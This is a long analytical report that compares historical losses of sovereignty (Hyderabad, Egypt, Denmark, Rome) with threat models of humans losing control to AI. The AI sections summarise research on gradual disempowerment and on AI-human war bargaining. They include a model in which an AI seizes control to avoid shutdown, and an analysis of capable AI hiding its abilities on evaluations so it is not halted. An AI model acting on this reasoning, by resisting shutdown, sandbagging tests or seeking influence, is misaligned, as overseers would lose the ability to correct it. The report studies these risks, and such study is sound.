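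In *East & West in the Fifth Century*, Peter Heather accepts what Croke shows about Marcellinus but thinks other scholars go too far when they conclude from it that people at the time noticed nothing important. The Greek histories of the period survive only in extracts, mostly about embassies and plots, so their silence on 476 proves little. One extract describes envoys from Odoacer and the Senate who came to Constantinople that autumn, told Zeno that the West no longer needed its own emperor, and handed over the imperial regalia.

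Heather also concludes from the eastern government's actions that officials in Constantinople knew the western empire was finished, whatever Zeno said about Nepos. In 468 the government sent a huge fleet to retake North Africa, at a reported cost of 130,000 pounds of gold. After the expedition failed, the government did not try again, and it made a lasting peace with the Vandals in late 476. It also stopped exchanging new laws with the West.

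The peace treaty is better evidence than the embassy, because Odoacer had arranged for the senators to say what suited him, and their message could also mean that one emperor now ruled both halves of the empire. The eastern government gave up its best chance of restoring western finances when it made peace with the Vandals. But the treaty only shows what a few well-informed people at court believed, and a landowner in Italy may have had no idea.

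In *The Historiographical Crisis of the Fifth Century*, Fröhlich (2025) gives another reason for the silence. Latin writers had produced many short chronicles between about 420 and 460, but this work broke off in the 450s and did not properly revive until around 500. The spread of official news and the system of dating years by consuls also faltered. As a result, few people were writing Latin chronicles when Romulus fell. If Fröhlich is right, the decline of the state had also weakened the means of recording its end.

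### How some countries regained control

Japan's Meiji Restoration of 1868 looks like a ruler recovering power after centuries without it. From 1603, shoguns of the Tokugawa family governed in the name of emperors who lived in Kyoto with great prestige but little influence. In 1858 the shogun's officials asked Emperor Kōmei to approve a trade treaty with the United States. He refused and they signed it anyway, but his refusal gave the shogun's enemies a cause.

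Those enemies included Satsuma and Chōshū, two large domains with their own revenue and soldiers. In January 1868 their allies seized the palace, declared that imperial rule had returned and went on to defeat the shogun's army. The new emperor, Meiji, was fifteen. Men from the winning domains made most of the important decisions in the following decades, so power passed mostly to another group of subjects rather than back to the throne. An earlier emperor, Go-Daigo, had tried to rule in person in 1333, but he depended on a general, Ashikaga Takauji, who turned against him within three years.

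In Egypt the state recovered control after the king had gone. History Today's *The Abdication of King Farouk* recounts how Farouk lost his throne to army officers on July 26, 1952. The British did not command these officers, but British troops stayed in the country. American diplomatic papers in the Office of the Historian's *United States Anxiety at the Impasse in the Anglo-Egyptian Negotiations* show that talks about the British base at Suez were still stuck around the start of 1953. In 1954, after guerrilla attacks had made the base expensive to hold, Britain agreed to leave. Its last soldiers left in June 1956.

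A month later President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn. The United States opposed the invasion and withheld financial help while the pound was under pressure, and British and French troops left by the end of the year. This was a clear test of control, because Britain was ready to fight over the nationalization and the Egyptian government's decision still stood. But Egypt had not won on the battlefield, and the result might have been different if the United States had backed Britain.

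Denmark was liberated as a result of battles elsewhere. On May 4, 1945, British radio announced that German forces in the country had surrendered. Leaders of the resistance had already been talking to the politicians who had cooperated with Germany. The two groups could restore parliamentary government quickly because most of its institutions, including the parties, ministries and local councils, had survived.

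The Nizam was less fortunate when the British left India in 1947 and he tried to keep Hyderabad independent. According to *From Raj to Republic*, a history of the period, people generally agreed that he had possessed and exercised sovereignty until then. India based its claims to the other princely states on agreements their rulers had signed, but it based its claim to Hyderabad on the wishes of the population and the "de facto supremacy" of the Indian government. An official paper on the dispute, Government of India (1948), reprinted Reading's letter as its first appendix.

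When the British, his old protectors, left India, the Nizam of Hyderabad did not regain the power his family had given up in 1798, because he had no army that could stand up to India's and no ally willing to provide one. Indian troops took Hyderabad in less than a week in September 1948, and he served as the state's ceremonial head until 1956. In some of these cases, titles helped by rallying people, but every recovery also needed soldiers or an outside power that weakened the controlling side.

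### Which functions moved first

| Case | Lost early | Lost later | What stayed in place | Clearest test of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal | Defense, then revenue (1765) | Courts and administration | The nawab's title and the emperor's name on coins | None that stands out |
| Hyderabad | Defense and foreign relations (1798) | Choice of chief minister (1804), final say over the succession (by 1862) | The throne, local laws, most revenue | Reading's letter (1926) |
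| Denmark | Defense (1940) | Foreign policy, some cabinet posts, freedom of parties | The king, parliament and ministries, until 1943 | The refused ultimatum (1943) |
| Egypt | Finances (1876), army (1882) | Choice of ministers (1884), succession (1914) | The throne and Egyptian ministers | Abdeen Palace (1942) |
| Western Rome | African revenue (439), then command of the army | Choice of emperors | The Senate, consuls and Roman law | Disputed |

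In all five cases, the ruler lost control of defense or revenue before losing the final say over who held high office. This order makes sense, because a ruler who depends on someone else's soldiers or money is in a poor position to reject that person's choice of minister. Whether defense or revenue went first varied. Egypt lost control of its finances first, while Hyderabad lost control of its defense first and the Nizam kept most of his revenue throughout. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and historians could dispute some of the dates.

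This section includes only rulers who kept their titles, so it cannot show how often rulers who lose power keep the throne. It leaves out, for example, the many Indian states that the British annexed outright and the governments that Germany removed or replaced in much of occupied Europe.

Most of the cases began with fighting. The East India Company won battles in Bengal, the British defeated an Egyptian army in 1882, and German troops invaded Denmark. Hyderabad comes closest to a loss of control without any war between the two sides. The Nizam asked the Company for protection against his enemies, paid for it, and then found the Company's next request harder to refuse.

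More seriously, historians know about these cases because something later exposed the loss of power. A ruler who never quarreled with his Resident would be unlikely to receive a letter like Reading's, whether he was powerless or agreed with the advice. The committee counted 562 states and estates in India in the 1920s, and its report describes open confrontations in only a handful of them. It chose those examples to show that Britain had a right to intervene, so it had little reason to collect cases in which a prince ignored the Resident and nothing happened.

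Some overlords left rulers real autonomy, though a ruler can control most daily business and still lose every dispute that the overlord cares about. The Danish cabinet blocked anti-Jewish laws for more than three years, and Indian princes made laws and ran courts that affected millions of people. Winterton's statement about "full liberty" was misleading about Hyderabad's chief minister, but it may have fairly described an ordinary year.

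The date of a test is also poor evidence of when control passed. Reading wrote his letter 128 years after the Nizam's first subsidiary treaty, and the tanks came to Abdeen Palace 60 years after the British occupied Egypt. Cromer had already overruled a khedive's choice of prime minister in 1893, almost 50 years before the tanks came.

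## How control could pass to AI systems without a war

People could come to depend on AI systems that do useful work cheaply, much as the Nizam of Hyderabad came to depend on the East India Company's troops. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of where this might lead, argues that people could permanently lose influence over their civilization even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system ever tried to seize power. CBS News has since covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

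### Institutions that no longer need people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, although they have never done so fully.
2. They do this for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labor and thought, so they have to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative.
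3. If AI replaces that labor and thought, the dependence disappears, and deliberate steering becomes less effective too.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more efficiently than people do.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens. They might eventually be unable to secure what they need to live.

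The second step matters most because this dependence protects people, even though nobody planned it that way. A company that treats its workers badly enough loses them, and a government that ruins its citizens loses their taxes. Governments also need some citizens to serve as soldiers, who may refuse to obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with helping to prevent nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could leave room for this kind of disobedience.

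Kulveit and colleagues expect a state that taxes AI profits instead of wages to have little reason to give its citizens a say. Oil states offer a partial test, because they already depend less than others on taxing their people. *Position* (2026) makes the same comparison and proposes that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to. Its claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich countries whose rulers share some of the oil money but very little power, which makes them a better illustration of disempowerment than a poor country would be. Norway is a counterexample, but it was a democracy long before it found oil.

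The third step is easier to doubt. Retired people do little paid work, yet many governments pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote. Votes could protect everyone else in the same way. But pensions also have the support of workers who expect to grow old, and human officials count the votes and pay the pensions. Nobody has seen how well voting protects people from a government that doesn't need them.

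Competition explains why people might let control pass to AI systems. A manager may prefer to employ people, but if AI does the work better for less money, rival firms will use it and take the manager's customers. Governments that compete with each other face the same pressure. In this account, those who refuse to replace people with AI eventually lose their positions to others who are willing.

### How a loss in one place spreads

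A government could try to protect workers by taxing or restricting AI. Companies that profit from AI would then have a reason to spend some of their profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they succeeded, they would earn more and could spend more next time. As in Fearon's model of concessions, each loss would make the next one harder for the government to resist.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of control begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. If AI distorts those values, voters choose worse policies, which let AI spread faster and distort the culture further. Its main evidence is that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and changed election results. Researchers still dispute how large those effects were, so the case that culture comes first is weaker than the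 case that social systems such as culture and politics affect one another.

Some of this could happen while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete first against teams of people and AI assistants, and only later against AI working alone. Such teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects values that people working without AI would not have chosen. Employment figures would look healthy, and a person's name would still be on the work.

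A single user can lose control in the same way. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a system that can only give advice. The system gains control as its user stops second-guessing it, and its answers affect how quickly that happens. A safety check before release might correctly show that no single answer can do much harm, but an answer can do more harm as the user's trust grows.

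### Christiano's earlier account

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good. Christiano expected machine learning to be much better at achieving measurable goals, because it is a very powerful form of trial and error.

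Institutions would then improve their figures while their real work got worse. Police forces could raise people's reported sense of security by hiding their own failures and suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded. The investors would have formal authority over their money but no de facto control of it.

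People would correct some of these problems by choosing better measures. Christiano thought this task would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would have to hand it to AI systems that also pursued something measurable. He doubted there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People would really be getting richer for a while, and experts could reasonably argue about whether AI systems served worse purposes than shareholders or corrupt officials do.

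In the second half of the essay, some AI systems do seek influence. Training rewards good performance, so a system that wants influence has a reason to perform well until it no longer needs to. Early on, such systems would make themselves useful and look harmless. They would become dangerous once society could no longer survive many of them failing at once. Christiano thought such a failure would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or another crisis, and would destroy a great deal.

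He also allowed for a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They might respond strongly, but their response would depend on the same automated institutions. In this report's terms, the order tests the leaders' control, and they learn the result too late to do anything about it.

Christiano later described one reason people might be unable to reverse such a decision. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined that people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees." People would have no one else to do the work, the AI workforce could stop them from undoing the change, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world would oppose undoing it.

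Christiano and Kulveit et al. disagree somewhat about the cause. In Christiano's account, institutions fail people because AI pursues the wrong measures, a problem that better training might fix. In Kulveit et al.'s account, institutions could fail people even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because the owners would still be competing with one another. Both accounts are chains of plausible steps, and neither includes a probability for the whole chain.

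### The date that matters

If nobody notices the transfer, the date of a visible takeover is a poor guide to when people should act. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that the important date is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. This could come years before AI systems hold any political power. He gives three examples:

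- A developer has a superhuman AI system under control but does not know how to make it safe. Rivals will soon release their own systems, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AI systems are spread through the economy and make so much money that nobody can gather enough political support to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power.
- AI is still not very capable except at persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that governments cannot take the risk seriously.

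In all three cases people still run every government and could go on doing so for some time.

A commenter objected that there may be no date when it became "too late" for people to keep control. If a net can catch a falling ball only at speeds up to about 20 meters per second, it is too late to save the ball two seconds after it starts to fall. With a net that works up to 40 meters per second, it is too late after four seconds. In the same way, the commenter argued, people lose a little influence with each missed opportunity, and the date when it became too late depends on what one assumes they could have done.

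Kokotajlo had already allowed that control might be lost gradually over several years, and that this might have begun long ago. In reply to the objection, he said that he measured the loss from the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that influence is gone. He had also tied the date to a particular group, which he called "we." The commenter is right that this leaves no single date for humanity. A legislature that can close data centers has a later point of no return than a researcher who can only publish warnings. The idea is still useful for planning, because a group can ask how long its own methods will keep working.

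Low influence also does not prove that the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence), and calls people permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic way to regain it. Denmark's government would have scored close to 0 in 1944, but the Danes recovered their independence the next year.

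### Why there might be a fight

These accounts assume that people and AI systems do not fight. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks war is relatively likely. He applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as people. He thinks the usual obstacles to a peaceful deal would be especially large in this case.

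The two sides would have trouble agreeing on who was stronger. Developers measure AI with tests, but a score on a multiple-choice exam can't be converted into a chance of winning a war. There has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and much of the fighting might be over information and computer networks. AI systems can also behave unexpectedly in new situations, and even their developers do not fully understand how they reach decisions. Goldstein suspects that many people will think of AI as a permanent servant and put their own chance of winning at 100 percent, which would give them little reason to negotiate.

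AI would also be growing stronger, which creates a commitment problem. More computing power and data have made models steadily more accurate, and some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly. If AI systems begin to improve themselves, their power could rise even faster. Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI system that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and people who give one up lose their main protection. An off switch, like Fearon's mountain pass, is hard to divide into small concessions.

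Finally, the two sides might not be able to keep a war limited. Schelling observed that enemies often respect obvious boundaries, such as a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons, because each expects the other to do the same. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory to spare in return for people sparing theirs. Goldstein illustrates the difficulty with a game:

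| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Payoff from limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

Both sides do best if both show restraint. With these numbers, though, restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to show it too. This is a better explanation of why a war might become worse than of why one would start.

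The argument about growing strength depends on how suddenly AI improves. Goldstein cites Fearon's finding that rational opponents can often bargain their way through a continuous shift in power. A jump in a test score does not always mean a jump in power, because an exam that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can make steady progress look sudden. Goldstein's model leaves out AI systems far stronger than people, and he compares a conflict with them to a person stepping on an anthill. If AI systems had such an advantage, there might be no bargaining and hardly any war.

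Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a starker conclusion. In his model, an AI system earns the same reward in each period it keeps running. People may shut it down, but it can end that risk by giving up some reward once to take control. Suppose it values each period at 99 percent of the one before, and people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down in each period. Cooperating is then worth about 50 periods of reward to it, and taking control is worth 99 minus what it gives up, so it does better to take control if it gives up less than about 49. If the system would lose nothing by confronting people, Saklakov shows that no stable peace is possible, because people who understand this will try to shut it down first.

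He assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds. If failure meant permanent shutdown, the system in this example would need about a 51 percent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside.

His formulas also allow for peace after people have lost control. Suppose people depend on the system so heavily that they would never shut it down. Cooperating is then worth 100 periods of reward to the system, more than the 99 it could get by taking control at no cost. The system has no reason to fight, since people have already given up the power it would be fighting over.

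### Compromise under law

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI training startup Mechanize, starts from the same theory of war and expects peace. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a series of online notes, he doubts that any one AI system will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with goals different from ours to join society and campaign for legal rights.

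He points out that power and wealth are usually spread among many competitors, and that one of them rarely holds more than about 80 percent. War is wasteful and risky, so an AI system seeking resources could do better by working and trading for them. Human weakness might also help keep the peace, because an AI system would gain very little by defeating people who pose no threat. AI systems might also support laws that protect weaker parties, because newer models will one day make today's systems obsolete too.

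A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, an online essay, likewise observed that bargaining models rarely predict war as the normal state, even between very unequal sides. But the same models predict very unequal settlements. If AI systems were certain to win and would lose a thousandth of what was at stake by fighting, people could keep at most a thousandth in a peaceful deal. The losses from a war might also seem small to an AI system that could otherwise expect to use the resources of the whole solar system.

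Others doubt that a large transfer could stay lawful. If AI systems came to own more than 95 percent of all capital within a few years but had no vote, human governments would be tempted to tax or seize it. An AI system might also decide to use its advantage quickly because people could soon replace it with a better-controlled model. Barnett accepted that a fast transfer was a serious problem and has called for flexible institutions that would give AI systems less reason to revolt.

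Goldstein and Barnett therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Goldstein also recommends trade, property rights for AI systems and a place for them in democratic politics. They differ mainly on whether the ordinary causes of war would be stronger between people and AI than between states.

They also differ from Kulveit and colleagues on what would count as a bad outcome. In 2023 Barnett described a future in which people retire and hand the real power to AI systems, but keep their titles. The systems are mostly content to serve at first, but their values drift and they eventually stop obeying. He called this very bad, and later said it was still his best guess at how things could go wrong. But he said he mainly objected to AI taking power by force. If people transferred power willingly, through law and trade, he thought the result would probably be good or at least morally neutral.

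### What a period of calm would mean

All five writers could look at ten peaceful years and find them consistent with their own expectations.

| Account | What the calm could mean | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | AI is replacing people one task at a time, and each step seems sensible | It might not end, even as people lose the means to support themselves |
| Christiano | The figures look good while the things they stand for get worse | Many systems fail together in a crisis, or leaders give an order that nobody follows |
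| Kokotajlo | The point of no return may be ahead or already past | AI visibly takes over, perhaps years later |
| Goldstein | Neither side expects to gain from a war yet | AI suddenly becomes stronger, or one side misjudges the other |
| Barnett | AI systems are getting what they want through trade and law | The law becomes too rigid for one side to accept |

Peace should give Goldstein, who predicts conflict, only limited reassurance. An AI system that expected to win later would keep the peace now, while people would have a reason to fight early because their relative power was declining. If people do not fight, they may have judged correctly that AI is no threat, or they may not have noticed that they are losing power. Peace would be stronger evidence against his prediction if AI had already passed through the stage of roughly human power, but even then it would not show that people were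 still in control.

Barnett would consider a peaceful transition a success, but peace would not show who was making the decisions. People would need other evidence, such as whether they could still take back delegated authority that AI systems or their owners wanted to keep.

### Whether AI is an opponent at all

When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, one reader objected that neither humans nor AI systems would form a united side. He replied that his argument needs only one AI system, or several acting together, to become strong enough to compete with states. They could start with something like a strike at a company that uses AI workers, then pool money. They could also fight a civil war without having a government. This answers the objection that AI systems could never act together, but a war with people and AI systems on both sides would be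 very different from the one he describes. The lack of a united human side may matter more for a quiet loss of control, because each group can gain by delegating to AI even if all groups lose when they all do it.

Another reader doubted that people could negotiate with AI any more than with a hurricane. If that reader is right, the bargaining model does not apply, since it requires two sides that compare a deal with a war. Gradual disempowerment would still be possible because it needs no opponent. It would also be harder to recognize, because people would have no enemy to blame.

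### Who gains, and who agreed to it

Handing over decisions is often sensible. Patients rely on surgeons and voters rely on governments without losing control of their lives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes delegation from loss of control by whether people can still change the goals, the rules and who has authority. By that standard, a hospital that uses AI for every diagnosis has kept control if it can change the system or return to human doctors.

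Barnett also makes a moral argument. The aristocracy lost much of its power in the industrial revolution, and few people now regret that. He suggests that people should see AI systems partly as they see their children, who will also inherit the world and run it differently. Someone who accepts this might still worry about consent, because people could agree to every purchase and contract along the way without ever agreeing to the final result. One critic asked him about AI systems that lawfully bought up farmland for other uses until people could no longer feed themselves. Barnett replied that he would consider mass destitution bad whoever caused it, but he expected so much wealth that providing for everyone would be easy.

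Control may instead pass to a small group of people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that AI which reliably does what people want could give the few who control it more power than anyone has ever had. On this view, talk of losing control "to AI" obscures the owners' power, much as the East India Company governed Bengal behind the nawab. This is a strong objection to treating humanity as the loser, but most people could lose their influence either way. The owners' own position might not be secure either. Christiano's investors keep their shares but depend on advisers they cannot check, and an owner who tried to run a company without AI would have to compete with companies that used it.

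Humanity may never have had this kind of control, since no one chose the world economy and most people in history had little say in how they were ruled. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have never served people fully, but they argue that rulers still needed human work, which put some limit on how badly they could treat everyone at once. A medieval king could ignore what his peasants thought, but he went hungry if none of them brought in a harvest. Losing that limit would matter even to people who had never voted.

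### Whether people would notice and resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual accounts leave out politics. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for depicting a society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies also push back. People who lose their jobs may organize, and others may mobilize against them. Some countries might adopt AI much faster than others. Jedlička expects reversals and sudden changes, and thinks fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology itself does.

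Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken resistance, and that AI could give governments new ways to influence what citizens believe. Christiano expected populist movements too, but thought that they would be poorly directed and that any country that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. These arguments explain how resistance could fail, but neither they nor Jedlička's historical comparisons establish whether it would.

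The timing of resistance probably matters more than whether it occurs. Strikes work while employers need the strikers, and new laws work while officials can still enforce them. If people rebelled only after AI had taken over most of the work, there could be a lot of open conflict with little chance of regaining control. Control would already have passed by then, so the start of the conflict would not show when it was lost.

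## How long humans keep leverage over AI

A weaker party, like the Danish cabinet under occupation, has leverage if it can withhold something useful or make itself hard to override. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks how long people would have such leverage over AI systems far more capable than themselves. Goldstein and Matthew Barnett mainly disagree about whether there would be a war, whereas Mohseni assumes a peaceful bargain and compares it with life before AI.

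### When people can stay as well off as before

In the model, humanity and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x. Five quantities matter most:

- Capability, κ (kappa), is how much of its own goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources.
- Independence, θ (theta), is the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps if people stop contributing. At θ = 0 it can do nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing.
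- The cost people can impose, γ (gamma), is the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- The share people need, x_h, is the share of resources that makes them exactly as well off as they were before AI.
- Alignment, α (alpha), is the weight the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal. It runs from 0 to 1.

If AI helps people do more with the resources they have, they need a smaller share of all resources to be as well off as before. Mohseni sets human welfare at 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources in human hands and s is the productivity of those resources. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. They reach that level again when sx = 1, so the share they need, x_h, is 1/s. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need a quarter of them.

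Now suppose the AI does not care about people at all, so α = 0. A deal that gives people x leaves the AI with κ(1 − x). If bargaining fails, it gets κ(θ − γ). It therefore accepts only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, which means that x has to be less than 1 − θ + γ. People need more than x_h to be better off than before. Both can be true only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

The right-hand side is human leverage. The first part, 1 − θ, is what people can withhold, and γ is the damage they can do. (The deal must also leave people enough to keep doing the work the AI relies on. The examples here assume that this takes less than x_h.)

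If x_h = 0.25, trade alone can protect people only while θ is below 0.75. At θ = 0.9, their cooperation is worth only 0.1 to the AI, so γ must exceed 0.15 for them to remain protected.

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out of the trade part of this condition, because greater capability equally raises what the AI gets from a deal and from working alone. But κ does affect γ, the fraction of the AI's potential output that people can destroy. If they can destroy at most 2 units, γ falls from 0.2 when κ is 10 to 0.02 when κ is 100.

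| Independence θ | γ must exceed | Damage needed at κ = 10 | Damage needed at κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No damage needed | None | None |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 25 |

In the last row, people rely entirely on threats. Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, which in biology means a relationship that benefits both partners, because the AI would do better if people did not exist.

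### A peaceful deal can leave people worse off

Even when a good deal is possible, people and AI may settle on a bad one. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For people, that could be much less than they had before AI, because the AI would still be there and could outbid them for land, energy and materials without attacking anyone.

Suppose a breakdown would cost people half of their earlier welfare, and the AI has all the bargaining power. With s = 4, it can offer them about 9.5 percent of the resources, which would give them half their earlier welfare. They have no reason to refuse, because refusing would leave them no better off. This can happen even at θ = 0, when the AI depends on them completely.

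Mohseni traces one illustrative path on which the AI grows more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. On this path, x_h is one-third, so a good bargain remains possible until θ reaches about 0.67. People fall below their old position much earlier, when θ is about 0.34. Across 16,384 combinations of assumptions, trade could have protected people in 62 percent of cases but did so in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

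### How much alignment would replace leverage

If the AI no longer needs people and they cannot hurt it, they keep their old standard of living only if it cares about them. Giving them x_h costs the AI κx_h of its own goal and produces 0.63 of human welfare. It prefers that to giving them nothing only if

α > κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63).

For x_h = 0.25, the required alignment is about 0.80 at κ = 10 and 0.975 at κ = 100. The requirement approaches 1 (perfect alignment) as capability grows.

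The exact numbers mean little because they depend on the units used for human welfare and for the AI's goal. Counting welfare in units a tenth as large would change 0.63 to 6.3 and lower the requirement at κ = 10 to 0.28. Only the rise toward 1 holds for any fixed choice of units, and it requires goals that are never satisfied, so that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people. When Mohseni ran the cases least favorable to people, the median requirement was 0.98 with such goals and 0.51 without them.

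Alignment would also have to survive competition among AI systems. A system that gives resources to people has less left for growth than one that keeps everything. If aligned systems give people a quarter of their resources, and misaligned systems lose half of theirs when caught, monitors have to catch more than half of the misaligned systems to stop them from spreading. This penalty can be as ordinary as a developer retiring a model or customers leaving it.

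The problem is worse if the monitors are AI systems from the same population. Suppose the average penalty is 40 percent when every monitor is aligned, and falls as the share of misaligned monitors grows. Misaligned systems then die out if they start below 37.5 percent of the population and take over if they start above it. All of this assumes that systems that keep more resources spread faster, which may not be true while people decide which models to copy.

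### Leverage belongs to whoever holds the bottleneck

The analysis so far has treated humanity as a single bargaining party, but an AI system that cannot run without electricians may not need any particular electrician. If several groups can supply the same work, they have reason to undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. Mohseni shows that this happens however much the AI depends on the work. A coalition of all the suppliers could hold out for more.

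In one computed example, 5 percent of the population controls something the AI needs, such as chips. This elite stays above its old position without any alignment (α) until θ reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above their old position when θ is 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that the rest of the population bargains from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict. If AI remains a tool with no goals, the same model describes a bargain between the people who control it and everyone else, and α measures how much the controllers care about other people.

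Bottlenecks of this kind already exist in the AI industry. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured them with an index that sums the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares, so a single supplier scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000, gallium production about 9,800, advanced chip packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, and the use of leading AI models about 1,150. Most people deal with the industry mainly as users of those models, where they control no bottleneck.

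These inputs make up a small share of the final cost, so a supplier has more power by refusing to sell than by raising its price. That power may not last. Akimitsu finds that mineral supply is concentrated mostly because of where companies built refineries rather than where the ores are, so other countries could build their own refineries.

### Why a simple rule for stopping AI could fail

The commitment problem gives people who expect to lose leverage a reason to stop AI development while they still can. Mohseni therefore recommends building mechanisms early that can bind AI to future terms, since people would negotiate any later arrangement from a weaker position.

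Humans also need to know when to stop an AI system. If the rule is to halt any system that tests as highly capable, a capable system that values continuing has a reason to do badly on the test. Suppose continuing is worth 100 to it and evaluators catch 80 percent of attempts to hide capability. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 20, so the system hides whenever the disadvantages of hiding add up to less than 20.

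An aligned system has the same incentive to hide its capability, and perhaps a stronger one if it expects to help people. Concealment would then not be evidence of misalignment, and a low score would not show that a system was weak. Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt a system should not depend on capability alone. The result assumes that the system understands the rule for halting it and that highly capable systems are rare enough for people to keep running those that look weak. Researchers have shown that language models can deliberately underperform when someone makes them do so, but not that the models have a motive to do it themselves.

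### Trade, growth and law as protection

The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. The supply of AI is limited, so it would be profitable to use it where its advantage is greatest and leave other work to people. Mohseni accepts that people would still add something, so θ is below 1. But if they add 10 percent to the AI's output and need 25 percent of the resources to live as before, their work will not support them at that level. Competition among AI systems for human workers would raise pay only up to the value of what the workers add. Smith makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into computing power, since it might then be profitable to starve people and build more AI.

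Economic growth could shrink the share of resources people need. If AI made resources 100 times as productive when people used them, x_h would be 0.01 and trade could protect people until θ reached 0.99. Mohseni replies that a fully independent AI with no concern for people would still lose something by leaving them even 1 percent, and that people will always need some land, food and energy. He is right about θ = 1, but growth could make the dangerous range of θ very narrow. Growth also weakens the claim about near-perfect alignment. If human productivity rose exactly in step with AI capability, an AI with all the bargaining power would need an alignment of about 0.73, however capable it became.

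An AI that did not need people might also leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that if the AI wanted nothing people had, the relationship would no longer benefit both sides, but people could live as they did before if bargaining failed. This hope depends on the AI having goals that can be satisfied. People who also want to be able to correct the AI would still need it to care about them to some degree, because correction interferes with even a modest goal.

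Finally, law might protect people after their work has lost its value. The economist Robin Hanson suggests they could live on income from property under laws that humans and AI both accept. In Mohseni's model, law protects a weak party by leaving violators worse off, so it adds to γ and has to keep pace with what the AI can produce. If a law still holds after people have lost all leverage, something else must be enforcing it. That could be another AI system, which would have to care about people, or a constraint inside the AI, which is a form of alignment.

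These replies follow from the model, but its pessimistic forecast depends on four untested assumptions. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will need people less, bargain better, suffer less from anything people do to it, and be able to impose larger losses on them. Nobody has measured θ for a real AI system. A single number may be too simple, because an AI system could manage without people in software long before it could manage without them in mining. The model also ignores stockpiles and delays. If people stopped making chips, existing ones would keep running for some time.

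### AI that could carry on without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, illustrated very high independence by defining a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain power stations and data centers. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power sources.

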